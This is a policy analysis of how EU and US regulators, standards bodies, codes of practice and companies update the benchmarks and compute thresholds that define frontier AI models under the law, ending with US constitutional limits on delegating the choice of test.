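2. The Commission adopts the act and notifies the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, at the same time.
3. Parliament and the Council have three months to object, and either of them can extend the period by another three. One objection is enough to stop the act.
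4. If neither objects, the act enters into force. This can happen sooner if both tell the Commission that they will not object.

Parliament and the Council can block a delegated act but cannot rewrite it. They can also revoke the Commission's power to adopt such acts at any time, although acts already in force remain valid. The power lasts for five years from August 1, 2024, and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects at least three months before it expires. The Commission has to report on the delegation at least nine months before expiry, by about November 2028.

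Three to six months is quick for a binding EU-wide rule, but some benchmarks do not last much longer. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro less than five months after making it. If the Commission had adopted a delegated act naming that benchmark on the day of the recommendation, the act would have been in force for less than two months at the time of the withdrawal. With the longer objection period, it would have entered into force after the withdrawal.

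A delegated act could avoid some of this delay by describing how to choose tests and convert thresholds, instead of listing the tests. The Commission would then need another delegated act only to change the method. This raises the constitutional question of whether EU law allows the Commission to leave the choice of test to someone else.

### Classifying one model at a time

The European Commission can designate individual models without changing any general rule. Under the procedure on its *Article 52* page, it judges each model by the criteria in Annex XIII. Parliament and the Council have no period in which to object, and the article sets no minimum length for the process.

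Suppose a developer trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the compute threshold, and the model matches the leading models on a new test of cyber skills. No delegated act mentions the test. The Commission could still consider the result without first updating a general rule, because Annex XIII includes benchmarks and evaluations among its criteria but doesn't name specific ones. It could not rely on that result alone, since recital 111 calls for an overall assessment of the criteria.

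Designation only adds models to the class, so a developer that wants to remove a model already above the compute threshold must use a different procedure. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition for high-impact capabilities, or of learning that it will. With the notification, the developer can argue that the model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, the model stays in the class.

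Granting exceptions on request works well if the threshold is right for most models and wrong for a few. If an outdated threshold covers dozens of ordinary models, each developer has to ask for an exception and the Commission has to consider every request. Reviewing them would take staff time that could have gone into updating the threshold.

A developer can ask the Commission to reassess a designation after six months, and again six months after a refusal. The request must contain "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision. This may cause difficulty when researchers discover that a benchmark contained faulty tasks all along, because it is unclear from the article whether a newly discovered fault counts as a new reason if it existed before the decision.

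The Commission can update Annex XIII itself by delegated act, but this does not seem to be a priority. *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that an internal document listed the criteria for designating systemic-risk models among the rules the Commission had moved down its 2026 agenda. In the meantime, the Commission can designate models under the existing criteria.

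### The dispute over the 10^25 FLOP threshold

Only a handful of models had been trained with more than 10^25 FLOP when the EU passed the AI Act. By the summer of 2025, many people thought this threshold was becoming too low, including the independent experts who had led the drafting of the *Safety & Security Chapter* of the EU's Code of Practice. They said so in a statement accompanying the chapter, which the European Commission published in July 2025.

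The experts had written the chapter on the assumption that it would apply to about five to 15 companies. They warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years, and suggested several remedies:

- raising the threshold;
- giving developers a fast and reliable way to contest the presumption;
- exploring thresholds based on something other than compute, including capabilities;
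- announcing that the Commission would enforce the duties only for risks specific to the most advanced models.

The last remedy would not need a delegated act, but it would leave the legal threshold unchanged. A company with a model above 10^25 FLOP would still legally have the duties and would depend on the Commission keeping to its announced priorities.

Later that month, the Commission appeared ready to update the threshold. It planned to inform member states on September 18 at a meeting of the European AI Board, where national representatives discuss the Act. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on local companies. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported revising the threshold and adding a way to rebut the presumption.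 The Commission preferred to handle the update separately from its wider simplification of EU digital rules, since it could revise the threshold without new legislation.

The Commission had enough time to adopt a delegated act before enforcement began in August 2026. If it had adopted one on the day of the September meeting, even a six-month objection period would have ended in March.

On April 9, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had still not committed to updating the threshold, although dozens of models were likely to pass it in the coming months.

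The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), dated July 8, amended many parts of the AI Act. It changed Article 97 to give the Commission delegated powers in two more areas. But the text of Article 51 in force on July 27 still contained the figure of 10^25.

Enforcement began on August 2 with the old threshold. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, can now demand documents, evaluate models and request access to them. Companies that do not comply risk fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

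The AI Board met again on November 18. The meeting included a review of technological developments, but the summary in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) mentions no plan to change the threshold. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have adopted a delegated act on the threshold. If it adopts one this month, the change would normally take effect in March 2027 at the earliest, 20 months after the drafters of the code called for it.

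The reasons for the delay are not entirely clear. Other work appears to have come first, since the priorities in the internal document from February were procedural rules for general-purpose models, regulatory sandboxes (supervised trials of AI systems) and market surveillance. The Commission may also have thought a change was not yet "necessary" because developers can rebut the presumption. Opposition from member states is a less likely explanation, at least for the delay in raising the threshold, because two of the largest were asking for a higher one.

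A new benchmark would require more work than a new compute figure. The Commission would have to choose the tests, obtain a reference model and convert the threshold, and it could make a mistake at each step. But a saturated benchmark might put more pressure on the Commission to act than an outdated compute threshold, because it may no longer show which models match the leaders. With an outdated compute threshold, it is still clear which models are covered, even if there are too many of them.

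### Rulemaking by US agencies

To replace a test in one of its regulations, a US agency usually has to go through notice-and-comment rulemaking. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes the steps. The agency publishes the proposed change in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and gives the public time to comment. It then responds to the comments and publishes the final rule, which generally takes effect at least 30 to 60 days later. The steps up to publication of the final rule take several months to several years.

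Rules with large economic effects also go through the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), a White House office that reviews costs and benefits and coordinates between agencies. This typically adds several months. Replacing a test while keeping the threshold at the same level of capability might be too minor for this review, because companies' duties should stay much the same. A change that brought many more developers under the law would be more likely to need it.

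An agency can skip the waiting period, or the whole notice-and-comment procedure, if it has "good cause", meaning that following the procedure would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest". In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs US export controls, waived the usual 30-day wait for an interim rule on selling advanced AI chips to China, according to *Legal Considerations*.

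Good cause seems easier to show when a secret benchmark leaks than when a benchmark saturates. If someone published all the questions and answers, the agency could argue that waiting a year would leave the law with a useless test. Saturation is more gradual, so an agency that had watched scores rise for two years would find it harder to explain why it could no longer wait.

Congress can avoid the uncertainty by writing a special procedure into the statute. It can let an agency shorten or skip the public comment period, exempt a rule from OIRA review, or set a deadline for the final rule. For AI tests, it could allow a short procedure when the agency replaces a test with an equivalent one and require the full procedure when the agency raises or lowers the threshold.

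Under such a rule, companies and agencies may disagree about whether two tests are equivalent. Each conversion from one test to another has a margin of error, and a developer whose model falls within it would want a chance to object. Outside researchers might also notice that a new test has faulty tasks or that its questions are already online. The comment period gives them a formal way to tell the agency before the test has legal effect. An agency using a shorter procedure could keep much of this benefit by publishing its calculations and accepting comments for, say, 30 days.

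The statute also has to give the agency broad enough power. For example, an agency that could update only the compute figure could not switch to a capability test. An agency without clear authority might avoid ambitious updates for fear of being sued, but a very broad power could raise constitutional objections.

### California, New York and Illinois

The final version of California's SB 1047 would have given the state's Government Operations Agency a narrow power of this kind. Until the end of 2026, the bill would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a cost of over $100 million. From January 1, 2027, the agency would have set the compute figure by regulation. It would also have set the compute figure for covered models that a developer had fine-tuned (trained further for a particular purpose). The bill's initial thresholds for these models were 3 × 10^25 FLOP and a cost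 of over $10 million.

If the agency had missed the date, the original definition would have stayed in force until the agency adopted a regulation. This would have prevented a gap in the law, but it would also have let the agency leave an old figure in place indefinitely.

The agency could not have changed the cost figures, which were part of the statute. Suppose a training run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP cost $120 million in the first year, and the price of computing then fell by half. A developer could repeat the run for $60 million, and the bill would not cover the new model even though it was just as capable. Lowering the compute figure would not have helped, because the bill covered only models that exceeded both the compute and cost figures. Only the legislature could have corrected this. The governor vetoed the bill, so California never tried this design.

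SB 53, the law that California did adopt, keeps the figure of 10^26 FLOP in the statute. It requires the state to reassess its definitions every year, but Maldonado points out that the reassessment can only advise the legislature, which then has to pass an amendment. The Commission can act on a review itself but has no fixed date for one.

One argument for this cautious approach is that legislators do not yet know which rules will work. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, call this an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act too early may lock in ineffective policies, but waiting may expose society to serious risks. SB 53 requires disclosures that are meant to give legislators better evidence for later rules. The argument supports caution in choosing a first test more than it supports keeping a test known to be outdated.

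New York's RAISE Act originally required training costs of at least $100 million and also covered distilled models, which are smaller models that a developer trains to imitate a larger one. Amendments in March 2026 removed both provisions and adopted the wording of California's law. Illinois's SB 315 and a bipartisan draft of a federal law in the House of Representatives also use California's threshold. The New York amendments show that a legislature can revise a definition soon after adopting it when there is enough political support.

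Matching definitions make compliance easier for developers, but they may soon diverge. If California's legislature raised its threshold after a yearly reassessment, a model could become exempt there but remain covered in the other two states until they amended their laws.

Maldonado suggests that Congress prevent this by asking CAISI, the federal AI testing centre at NIST, to develop a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly. CAISI already has relevant experience comparing models across different tests. Maldonado also wants it to consult the private sector. Developers know a lot about current tests, but they have an interest in which ones the centre chooses.

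### The federal cyber tests

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, is the clearest current example of a government choosing its own capability tests. The text in the Federal Register makes the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency responsible for the classified benchmarking process. They must consult several others, including NIST. The NSA's director, who sets the threshold, must also consult other officials.

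The agencies must "maintain" the process as well as develop it, so they are responsible for revising the tests. The order does not say how often to do this, and it does not require them to announce changes or invite comments. They share their assessments with developers "as appropriate".

The results determine which models are covered, but coverage creates no duties for a developer that stays out of the programme. A developer that joins can ask the government whether a model under development meets the threshold. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, which the developer and the government choose together. The order also directs agencies to help operators of critical infrastructure, such as rural hospitals and local utilities, get access to cybersecurity tools, which can include covered models.

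The agencies had 60 days to prepare the framework, and a White House official said they finished on time (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). Even a fast notice-and-comment procedure would probably have taken longer. But the agencies could move quickly partly because participation was voluntary. If Congress made it compulsory, developers would have more reason to challenge the tests, and secret questions would be harder to defend in court.

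The Congressional Research Service notes that the order relies on existing funding and does not make clear what resources the agencies have for developing benchmarks, or exactly which organisation should do what. Dangerous models could escape review if major developers refuse to take part, if the criteria are too narrow or if the review is too short.

The government has also acted outside this process. According to the same analysis, the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. This kind of measure lets officials respond to one model without waiting for a general threshold, as does the EU's power to designate a single model.

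A later president can also revoke an executive order without Congress's approval, as happened to Executive Order 14110 after less than 15 months. A statute would give a testing programme more time to build up staff and a record of older models to compare with new ones.

### Speed, staffing and political pressure

The procedures differ in how long they take and in what happens when nobody uses them.

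| Procedure | Who makes the change | Time | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU delegated act | Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | Usually three to six months after adoption, with no limit on the time before it | 10^25 FLOP remains |
| EU designation of one model | Commission | No fixed period | The model stays out of the class unless it meets the general rule |
| US notice-and-comment rulemaking | Agency | Several months to several years | The old rule remains |
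| SB 1047, final text (never law) | Government Operations Agency | First regulation due by January 1, 2027 | The original definition remains |
| SB 53 | Legislature, after advice | Yearly review, with no deadline for an amendment | 10^26 FLOP remains |
| Executive Order 14409 | NSA director for the threshold, three bodies for the tests | 60 days for the first version, then no schedule | The old tests and threshold remain |

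The main argument for giving these decisions to agencies is that agencies can employ specialists and follow the technology all year. The AI Office seems to do this to some extent. In November 2026 it briefed the Act's Advisory Forum, which brings together companies and civil society groups, on new capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research.

But the office is understaffed. The drafters of the code's safety chapter wanted the Commission's AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff. When enforcement began a year later, the unit responsible had 36, according to Stan. The drafters also observed that officials were so busy with urgent deadlines that it was "nobody's job" to scan the frontier of AI development. They recommended a separate foresight unit, and higher pay and faster recruitment for technical experts, as at the UK's AI Security Institute.

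The workload has grown since then. Uuk reports that by November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. The same officials may have to choose between investigating a current incident and reviewing a benchmark that still mostly works, and the review is easier to postpone.

Capability thresholds would need more staff than compute thresholds do, because someone has to run the tests or check the developer's results. In an open letter to EU leaders in November 2026, several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers warned that the Act's most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about both compute and evaluation results. Without that capacity, a regulator could adopt a new test and still depend on developers to run it.

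Political pressure can also weaken a rule before anyone uses it. President Trump called off a signing ceremony for the cyber order in May 2026, reportedly after technology executives objected (SiliconANGLE, *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order*, 2026). Earlier drafts reportedly gave the government access to models for 90 days, rather than the 30 in the final order. A&O Shearman's *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* describes the shorter period as a compromise between officials focused on national security and those opposed to regulation. In California, amendments removed the capability comparison from SB 1047 after complaints about the bill's effect on innovation.

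The EU's compute threshold is different because the companies that wanted fewer duties and many experts who worried about AI risk would have accepted the same change. To keep its tests up to date, an agency therefore needs a reason to act by a particular date as well as protection from lobbying.

A statutory deadline can prompt an agency to update a test, but its effect depends on what happens when the agency misses it. If the old test stays in force, anyone who benefits from that test has a reason to encourage delay. If the threshold lapses, the companies it covers would benefit from delay because they would no longer have duties under it. The law could instead impose a temporary compute threshold that covers somewhat more models than the old test did. Developers would then have a reason to help the agency finish on time, though some harmless models would be covered in the meantime.

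## Updates by standards bodies, codes of practice and companies

A government that cannot update its own tests quickly can let others choose them. The law sets a general duty, such as testing a model with up-to-date methods, and the details come from a standards committee, a code of practice or the developer.

In the laws covered here, these updates mostly change how developers must test the models a law covers, not which models it covers. An outdated test can therefore lead to a poor assessment of a model's dangers, but it does not free the developer from its legal duties.

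### How a harmonised standard gains legal effect

A harmonised standard is a technical standard that a European standards organisation writes at the European Commission's request. Companies that follow it benefit from a presumption that they comply with the parts of EU law it covers. The European Commission explained the procedure in February 2026, in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions:

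1. The Commission sends a request to one or more of the three recognised organisations, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI.
2. A technical committee drafts the standard. Commission officials can attend meetings and explain the law, but they do not vote or write the text.
3. National standards bodies and the public comment on the draft in a stage called the enquiry. The national bodies then normally hold a final vote.
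4. The Commission checks the finished standard against the law and its own request. Any tests in the standard should be reproducible, and the wording should leave no room for arbitrary choices.
5. If the standard passes, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. The presumption of compliance begins only then.

A member state or the European Parliament can still object after publication, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the reference.

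The Commission can refuse a standard but cannot rewrite its technical content, so if a committee chose a saturated benchmark, the Commission could not replace it with a harder test. For high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or law enforcement, the Commission could write its own "common specifications" instead, but in February it had no plans to do so.

### The delays at JTC 21

CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee for AI standards, JTC 21, in June 2021. In May 2023, before the AI Act was final, the Commission asked it to deliver standards on high-risk systems by April 2025, but the committee missed that deadline.

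The European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, updated in October 2026, gives the second deadline as August 2025, while a presentation published by the Council of the EU gives it as August 2026. The committee had finished none of the requested standards by August 2025 and only one by August 2026.

| | Planned | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Standards for high-risk systems | April 2025, then August 2025 or August 2026 | One in effect by October 2026, the rest still in development |
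| Legal duties for high-risk systems | August 2026 | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| Standards for general-purpose models | No date | No request from the Commission by October 2026 |

The finished standard, EN 18286, covers quality management, meaning the procedures a company uses to keep its AI systems in line with the law. The committee sent the draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), to national members in October 2025. CEN and CENELEC approved the final version in June 2026, as they announced in *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*. It took legal effect on October 14, 2026, when the Commission published its reference, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. That was 41 months after the original request.

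In February 2025, two months before the first deadline, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with how detailed the technical requirements were and how the standards fitted together. The committee also could not simply adopt ISO/IEC 42001, a widely known international standard for managing AI. The Commission examined it and rejected it because it uses "risk" in a different sense from the AI Act.

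CEN and CENELEC tried to speed up the development of standards in the autumn of 2025. They put new projects on hold and turned to small drafting groups, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). They also decided that a delayed standard could skip the final vote if the enquiry went well, which CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls exceptional and temporary. When the vote is skipped, the committee deals with comments from the enquiry in the next version of the standard.

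That shortcut would be risky for a standard that contained a benchmark. If a researcher pointed out during the enquiry that 25 of the benchmark's 500 answers were wrong, the faulty version could still take legal effect and remain in force until the committee finished a new edition.

The delays also changed the law. The Digital Omnibus, the 2026 act that amended the AI Act, gives the missing standards as one reason for postponing the rules on high-risk systems. A legislature that relies on a standards body for its tests may have to either enforce a duty without an agreed test or wait for one.

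### Review cycles and fixed editions

CEN and CENELEC normally review a published standard at least once every five years. Many AI benchmarks do not last that long, and some become saturated within two years.

In October 2026 the Commission proposed procedures that would cut the average time to develop a standard from six years to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). The proposal would also let companies use interim results to support a claim of compliance, and let other organisations contribute when a need is urgent or highly specialised. These two changes could matter more for AI tests than the shorter average, since even four years is a long time for a benchmark. Parliament and the Council still have to examine the proposal.

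Standards are better suited to describing how to test. A committee could specify how to report the number of attempts, estimate statistical error and check for contamination, and most of that advice would still apply if the benchmark changed. JTC 21 already has a project of this kind, a draft standard on evaluation methods for accurate computer vision systems, which is listed on Luxembourg's Portail Qualité.

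US federal agencies often "incorporate by reference" private standards, which makes the standards legally binding without reprinting them in the regulation. The Office of the Federal Register must approve each incorporation. Its rules limit the approval to one edition, so federal regulations can incorporate an outside test only by static reference.

If a federal regulation had incorporated the original version of the capability test SWE-bench Pro, for example, developers would still have had to use its broken tasks after researchers published a cleaned version. The agency would have needed a new rulemaking to adopt the correction.

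Without a fixed edition, however, the owner of a benchmark could change companies' legal duties by uploading a new file. Developers would have no notice, and nobody accountable to the public would have approved the change. An agency could avoid some of the delay by describing an acceptable test without naming one, as an EU delegated act could, but this raises a similar constitutional question.

### The EU code of practice

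The EU had no harmonised standard for general-purpose models when their developers' duties began in August 2025, so it relied on a code of practice. The AI Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them with protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. Independent experts worked with hundreds of companies, researchers and civil society groups to turn this and other duties into more detailed commitments in the code. They began in autumn 2024 and finished in July 2025, about two months late but much faster than JTC 21.

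Under the code's safety chapter, companies that sign the code commit to evaluations that are at least state of the art for each systemic risk. The chapter does not prescribe particular benchmarks. Companies can use question sets, practical tasks, attempts to break a model's safeguards, or trials that measure how much a model helps people. The evaluations must be rigorous, and testers must try to bring out the model's full abilities, so they cannot use a deliberately weak harness.

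Because the duty refers to the state of the art, a signatory should replace a test when better ones appear, even if nobody has revised the code. A company that still relied on a saturated biology test after others had moved to harder ones would probably be in breach. When the duty to switch begins is less clear, because experts may disagree about whether a new benchmark is better. For example, a signatory that adopted SWE-bench Pro in March 2026 might have seemed up to date then but careless by July, when OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

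Signatories to the code choose their own tests and define their own risk tiers, the levels of capability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. They must report their evaluations to the AI Office, which sees the reasoning behind both choices and can question the choice of test.

### Benchmark comparisons in the code

Benchmark scores have a more direct effect in the code's rules for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The signatory must have reason to consider the reference model's risks acceptable. If a new model qualifies for a particular risk, the signatory has lighter duties and does not need independent outside evaluators to test it for that risk.

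The developer has to show three things:

- It does not foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm in question.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant, up-to-date benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error.
- It knows of no other difference between the models, for example in their design or safeguards, that could increase the risk.

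Saturation can make this comparison between two models misleading. If the reference model scores 97 percent on a test where faulty questions put the practical maximum at 97, a much stronger model will also score 97 and appear no more dangerous. Contamination could have the same effect if it inflated only the reference model's score.

The words "negligible margin of error" are also open to interpretation. Suppose the reference model scores 60 percent on a 500-question test and the new model scores 62 percent. The standard error of the difference is about 3.1 points under the textbook formula, so a developer could say that the new model has not clearly improved. On a 10,000-question test, the standard error would be about 0.7 points, and the same difference would be hard to dismiss. A developer that wanted the lighter duties would therefore have a reason to prefer the shorter test.

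The other two conditions reduce this problem. A developer that knows its new model is much more capable cannot rely on equal scores alone. The benchmarks must also be state of the art, which should exclude a saturated test if a suitable harder one exists.

### Revising and signing the code

The AI Act requires the AI Office to encourage and facilitate reviews of codes of practice "as appropriate", particularly as new standards emerge, but sets no date for them. The AI Office would probably reconvene experts and companies for a substantial revision, but signatories can replace their tests without a revision to the code.

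Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined when it came out. Developers of systemic-risk models have the same duties under the Act whether or not they sign. Signatories can point to the code to show how they comply, while other developers must show compliance in another adequate way. The Commission can also take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

The Commission presents the code as a practical tool comparable to a harmonised standard, but the European Parliament points out that only a harmonised standard gives a presumption of conformity. Signing the code therefore gives a company some reassurance about its choice of tests, but the AI Office can still find an evaluation inadequate.

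### Company frameworks under SB 53

California's SB 53 gives companies more freedom than the EU code. It does not require the tests in a developer's safety framework to be state of the art. Developers must explain how they take national, international and industry standards into account, but they can differ on which ones matter.

A developer that changes its tests has to go through these steps:

1. It must review the framework at least once a year and update it as appropriate. The framework itself must describe what would trigger an update.
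2. If it makes a material modification, it must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days.
3. From then on, it must comply with the new version. It must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk in the transparency report for each new frontier model.

The company does not need the state's approval for the change and can explain it afterwards. SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework. The attorney general could therefore act against a company that gave a dishonest reason for a change, but would find it harder to act against an honest company with a weak test.

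The statute does not define "material modification". Companies tend to describe dangerous abilities in general terms in their frameworks and leave the individual tests to reports on each model. If a company promises only "appropriate biology evaluations" in its framework, it can replace every biology test without changing the framework, and the 30-day rule might never apply.

OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. It published its audit of the benchmark, so outsiders could judge its reasons, but it didn't need anyone's permission to change tests.

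In its virology trial for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic kept the same test but lowered the warning level from an average of 4.5 critical errors to 1.8. The change did not affect the outcome for Opus 4.6. But if the average had been 3, the change would have determined whether the result was a warning sign, and the company that wanted to release the model would have made that decision.

Other legislatures have followed California's approach. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks and lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as well as laws in California, New York and Illinois. Illinois also requires a yearly third-party audit, but the auditors check whether companies comply with their own standards, according to *Show Your Work* from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. An auditor could therefore find a company fully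 compliant with its framework even if the company used a test that no longer measured anything useful.

### The outside evaluators in the Massachusetts bill

In July 2026 the Massachusetts Senate added rules for frontier AI to a large economic development bill. The rules would require developers to hire outside organisations to judge the dangers of their models, independently of the companies' own guidelines. *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026) describes this as a first for a US state. The evaluators would look for risks of catastrophes that kill or seriously injure at least 50 people or cause at least $1 billion in property damage.

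The Massachusetts Legislature's *Senate No. 3224* (2026), an amendment to the bill, sets out how this would work:

- The developer publishes a risk report and updates it at least every 180 days. Each update compares the level of risk with the previous report.
- An outside evaluator examines the models at least once every 120 days. It gets access to the developer's most capable models and to unredacted documents.
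- The evaluator makes its own assessment of each catastrophic risk, including how far the models can automate AI research. It also reviews the developer's methods and says whether it disagrees with the conclusions.
- It publishes a version of its report, with some redactions, within 30 days of giving the full report to the developer.

The amendment does not name any tests. The evaluator chooses its methods and describes them in the report, so it could drop a saturated benchmark at the next evaluation without a change to the law. Evaluations would take place at least three times a year. But two evaluators could use different tests, and a change in their findings might then come from the tests rather than the model. To compare the results, a regulator would need evaluators to run the old and new tests side by side, which the amendment doesn't require.

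Evaluators could not depend on the developer financially, and the developer could not link their pay to the outcome. The developer could still choose its evaluators and pay them market rates if no other funding was available. There are few large frontier developers, so an evaluator could struggle to stay in business after losing one or two as clients. The attorney general would publish standards for evaluators' qualifications and explore a licensing system and pooled funding. The attorney general could also rate evaluators on rigour and their record of finding problems, which would give them a reason to be thorough.

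Anthropic supports the proposal, but OpenAI prefers the Illinois approach. Donnie Fowler of OpenAI compared the Illinois audit to a yearly car inspection and the Massachusetts evaluations to taking the engine apart and rebuilding it. OpenAI also warns that the reviews would delay cybersecurity models that could protect against the same risks. The amendment requires regular evaluations but does not say that a model must pass one before release, so any delay would probably come from the work involved. According to Ryan, the state could not use the findings to halt development.

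Two trade associations, CCIA and SIIA (2026), opposed an earlier version of the bill because they thought its yearly audits would be hard to carry out. In Illinois, technology groups had objected more specifically that there were no certified auditors, auditing methods or agreed safety standards. This is a serious problem for a law that takes effect quickly, and the Massachusetts evaluations would begin as early as January 2027. The attorney general would have a year to prepare the plan for developing qualified evaluators, so the first evaluations could take place before those standards existed.

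The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told Massachusetts lawmakers that new evaluation criteria become obsolete almost as soon as they appear, and that states would end up measuring AI inconsistently. The objection about obsolescence is stronger against a law that names a test than against one that lets evaluators change it. The objection about inconsistency is stronger against the Senate's proposal, because results are harder to compare when evaluators can change the test.

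The bill may not pass. The House version has no frontier AI rules, and a committee from both chambers has been trying to agree on a common text since July 30. *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026) reports that the talks were still stuck on December 3. The bill will lapse if the two chambers have not passed it by the end of the session on January 5, 2027.

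In early September 2026, California's legislature passed a measure on "Independent Verification Organizations" that can test frontier models before release, according to *US needs nimble approach to technological governance* (Albergotti, 2026). Albergotti doubts that such laws can keep up and points to the expense of testing, since modern models are so large that testers need other AI models to analyse them.

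### Private flexibility and its risks

The routes differ most in how quickly a test can change and in who can stop a bad change.

| Route | Who chooses the test | Time to change it | What the public sees | Check on the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonised standard | Committee of experts | Usually years | Drafts at the comment stage and the final standard | Commission can refuse it |
| EU code | Developer, within the state of the art | No fixed period | Summaries in some cases | AI Office can challenge it |
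| SB 53 | Developer | No fixed period | Framework and report summaries, with redactions | Attorney general, mainly for broken promises or false statements |
| Massachusetts proposal | Outside evaluator | At most 120 days to the next evaluation | Evaluator's report, with redactions | Qualification standards and possibly ratings |

The case for leaving tests to companies rests on their knowledge as well as their speed. Ziosi and colleagues note that frontier developers have much of the relevant technical expertise. Developers can test unfinished models, see the training data and notice when a benchmark has leaked. A public list of approved tests could also encourage companies to train models for those tests and neglect dangers the list left out. If several companies try different methods, regulators can learn which ones work before making any compulsory.

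One objection to letting companies update the tests is that they would be choosing the tests they have to pass. A stricter test can delay a product or require expensive safeguards, so the company that knows most about the tests also has the strongest reason to prefer an easy one. Even a company acting in good faith may be more easily persuaded by the arguments for the more convenient of two defensible tests. Competition can add to the pressure if a rival has chosen a weaker test and released its model sooner.

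Standards committees also have conflicts of interest, but these are harder to see. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman that large companies dominate JTC 21. A survey by one of the committee's own task groups found that civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the members. Both claims are hard to check because the committee does not publish its members' employers, and the Commission says it doesn't have this information. The number of members is also a poor measure of who has the time and staff to write the drafts. In November 2026 the Ombudsman asked the Commission to improve transparency (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

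The argument for letting a company choose its own tests is strongest when the results guide its safety work and a regulator or outside evaluator can examine them. It is much weaker when the results decide whether the law applies to the company at all, because the company could then escape all its other duties by choosing a convenient test. SB 53 avoids this by using training compute and revenue to decide which companies have to write a framework.

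A legislature could require any developer that replaces a safety test to publish results for at least one model on both the old and new tests, along with the old and new warning levels. Outsiders could then see whether the new test was easier to pass, and the developer would keep most of its flexibility because it would not need permission to switch.

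## Constitutional limits on delegating the choice of test

Constitutions generally reserve lawmaking for elected legislatures, so a developer could challenge a law that leaves the choice of test to someone else. The challenge's chance of success depends mainly on who chooses the test and how much guidance the legislature gives them.

An invented statute can illustrate the rules. It defines a covered model as "one that meets the capability level set by the agency's current tests". Developers of covered models must assess their dangers and report to the agency, which can fine those that don't. The agency can replace an outdated test at any time. But because the definition doesn't specify which abilities matter or how capable a model has to be, the agency also decides which models the law covers.

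### The intelligible-principle test

The US Constitution gives all federal legislative power to Congress. Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress may not delegate this power, but it may let an agency decide how to carry out a law. Since 1928 the Supreme Court has asked whether Congress gave the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. Congress must make clear both the general policy and the limits of the agency's power.

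Most statutes easily survive a nondelegation challenge. The Supreme Court has used the doctrine to strike down federal statutes only twice, both in 1935. One statute let the president ban shipments of certain petroleum products without setting any policy on when to do so. The other let him approve "codes of fair competition" for whole industries with almost no standards. The Court has upheld many broad delegations since then, such as the power to set air-quality standards at the level "requisite to protect the public health".

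The most useful recent case for AI tests is the U.S. Supreme Court's *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). It concerned a fund that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) makes telecommunications companies pay into, which subsidises communications services for rural areas, people on low incomes, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. Congress had described what the fund should support as an "evolving level" of service that the FCC would set periodically as technology advanced. Consumers' Research, a non-profit group, argued that this let the FCC redefine the programme as it liked.

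The Court upheld the scheme by six votes to three. Justice Kagan wrote that the programme would have become obsolete if Congress had limited it to, for example, a landline in every home. The FCC could subsidise new services over time, but it had to apply the same criteria to each one. The service had to be affordable, already used by a substantial majority of residential customers, and essential to education, health or safety.

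The ruling suggests that Congress can let an agency keep its AI tests up to date. The invented statute is still vulnerable because it lets the tests change but gives no criteria for choosing them. A court would look for guidance in the rest of the statute, where a section on preventing AI-assisted biological attacks, for example, might be enough. If the court found nothing, the statute would look more like the petroleum law of the 1930s.

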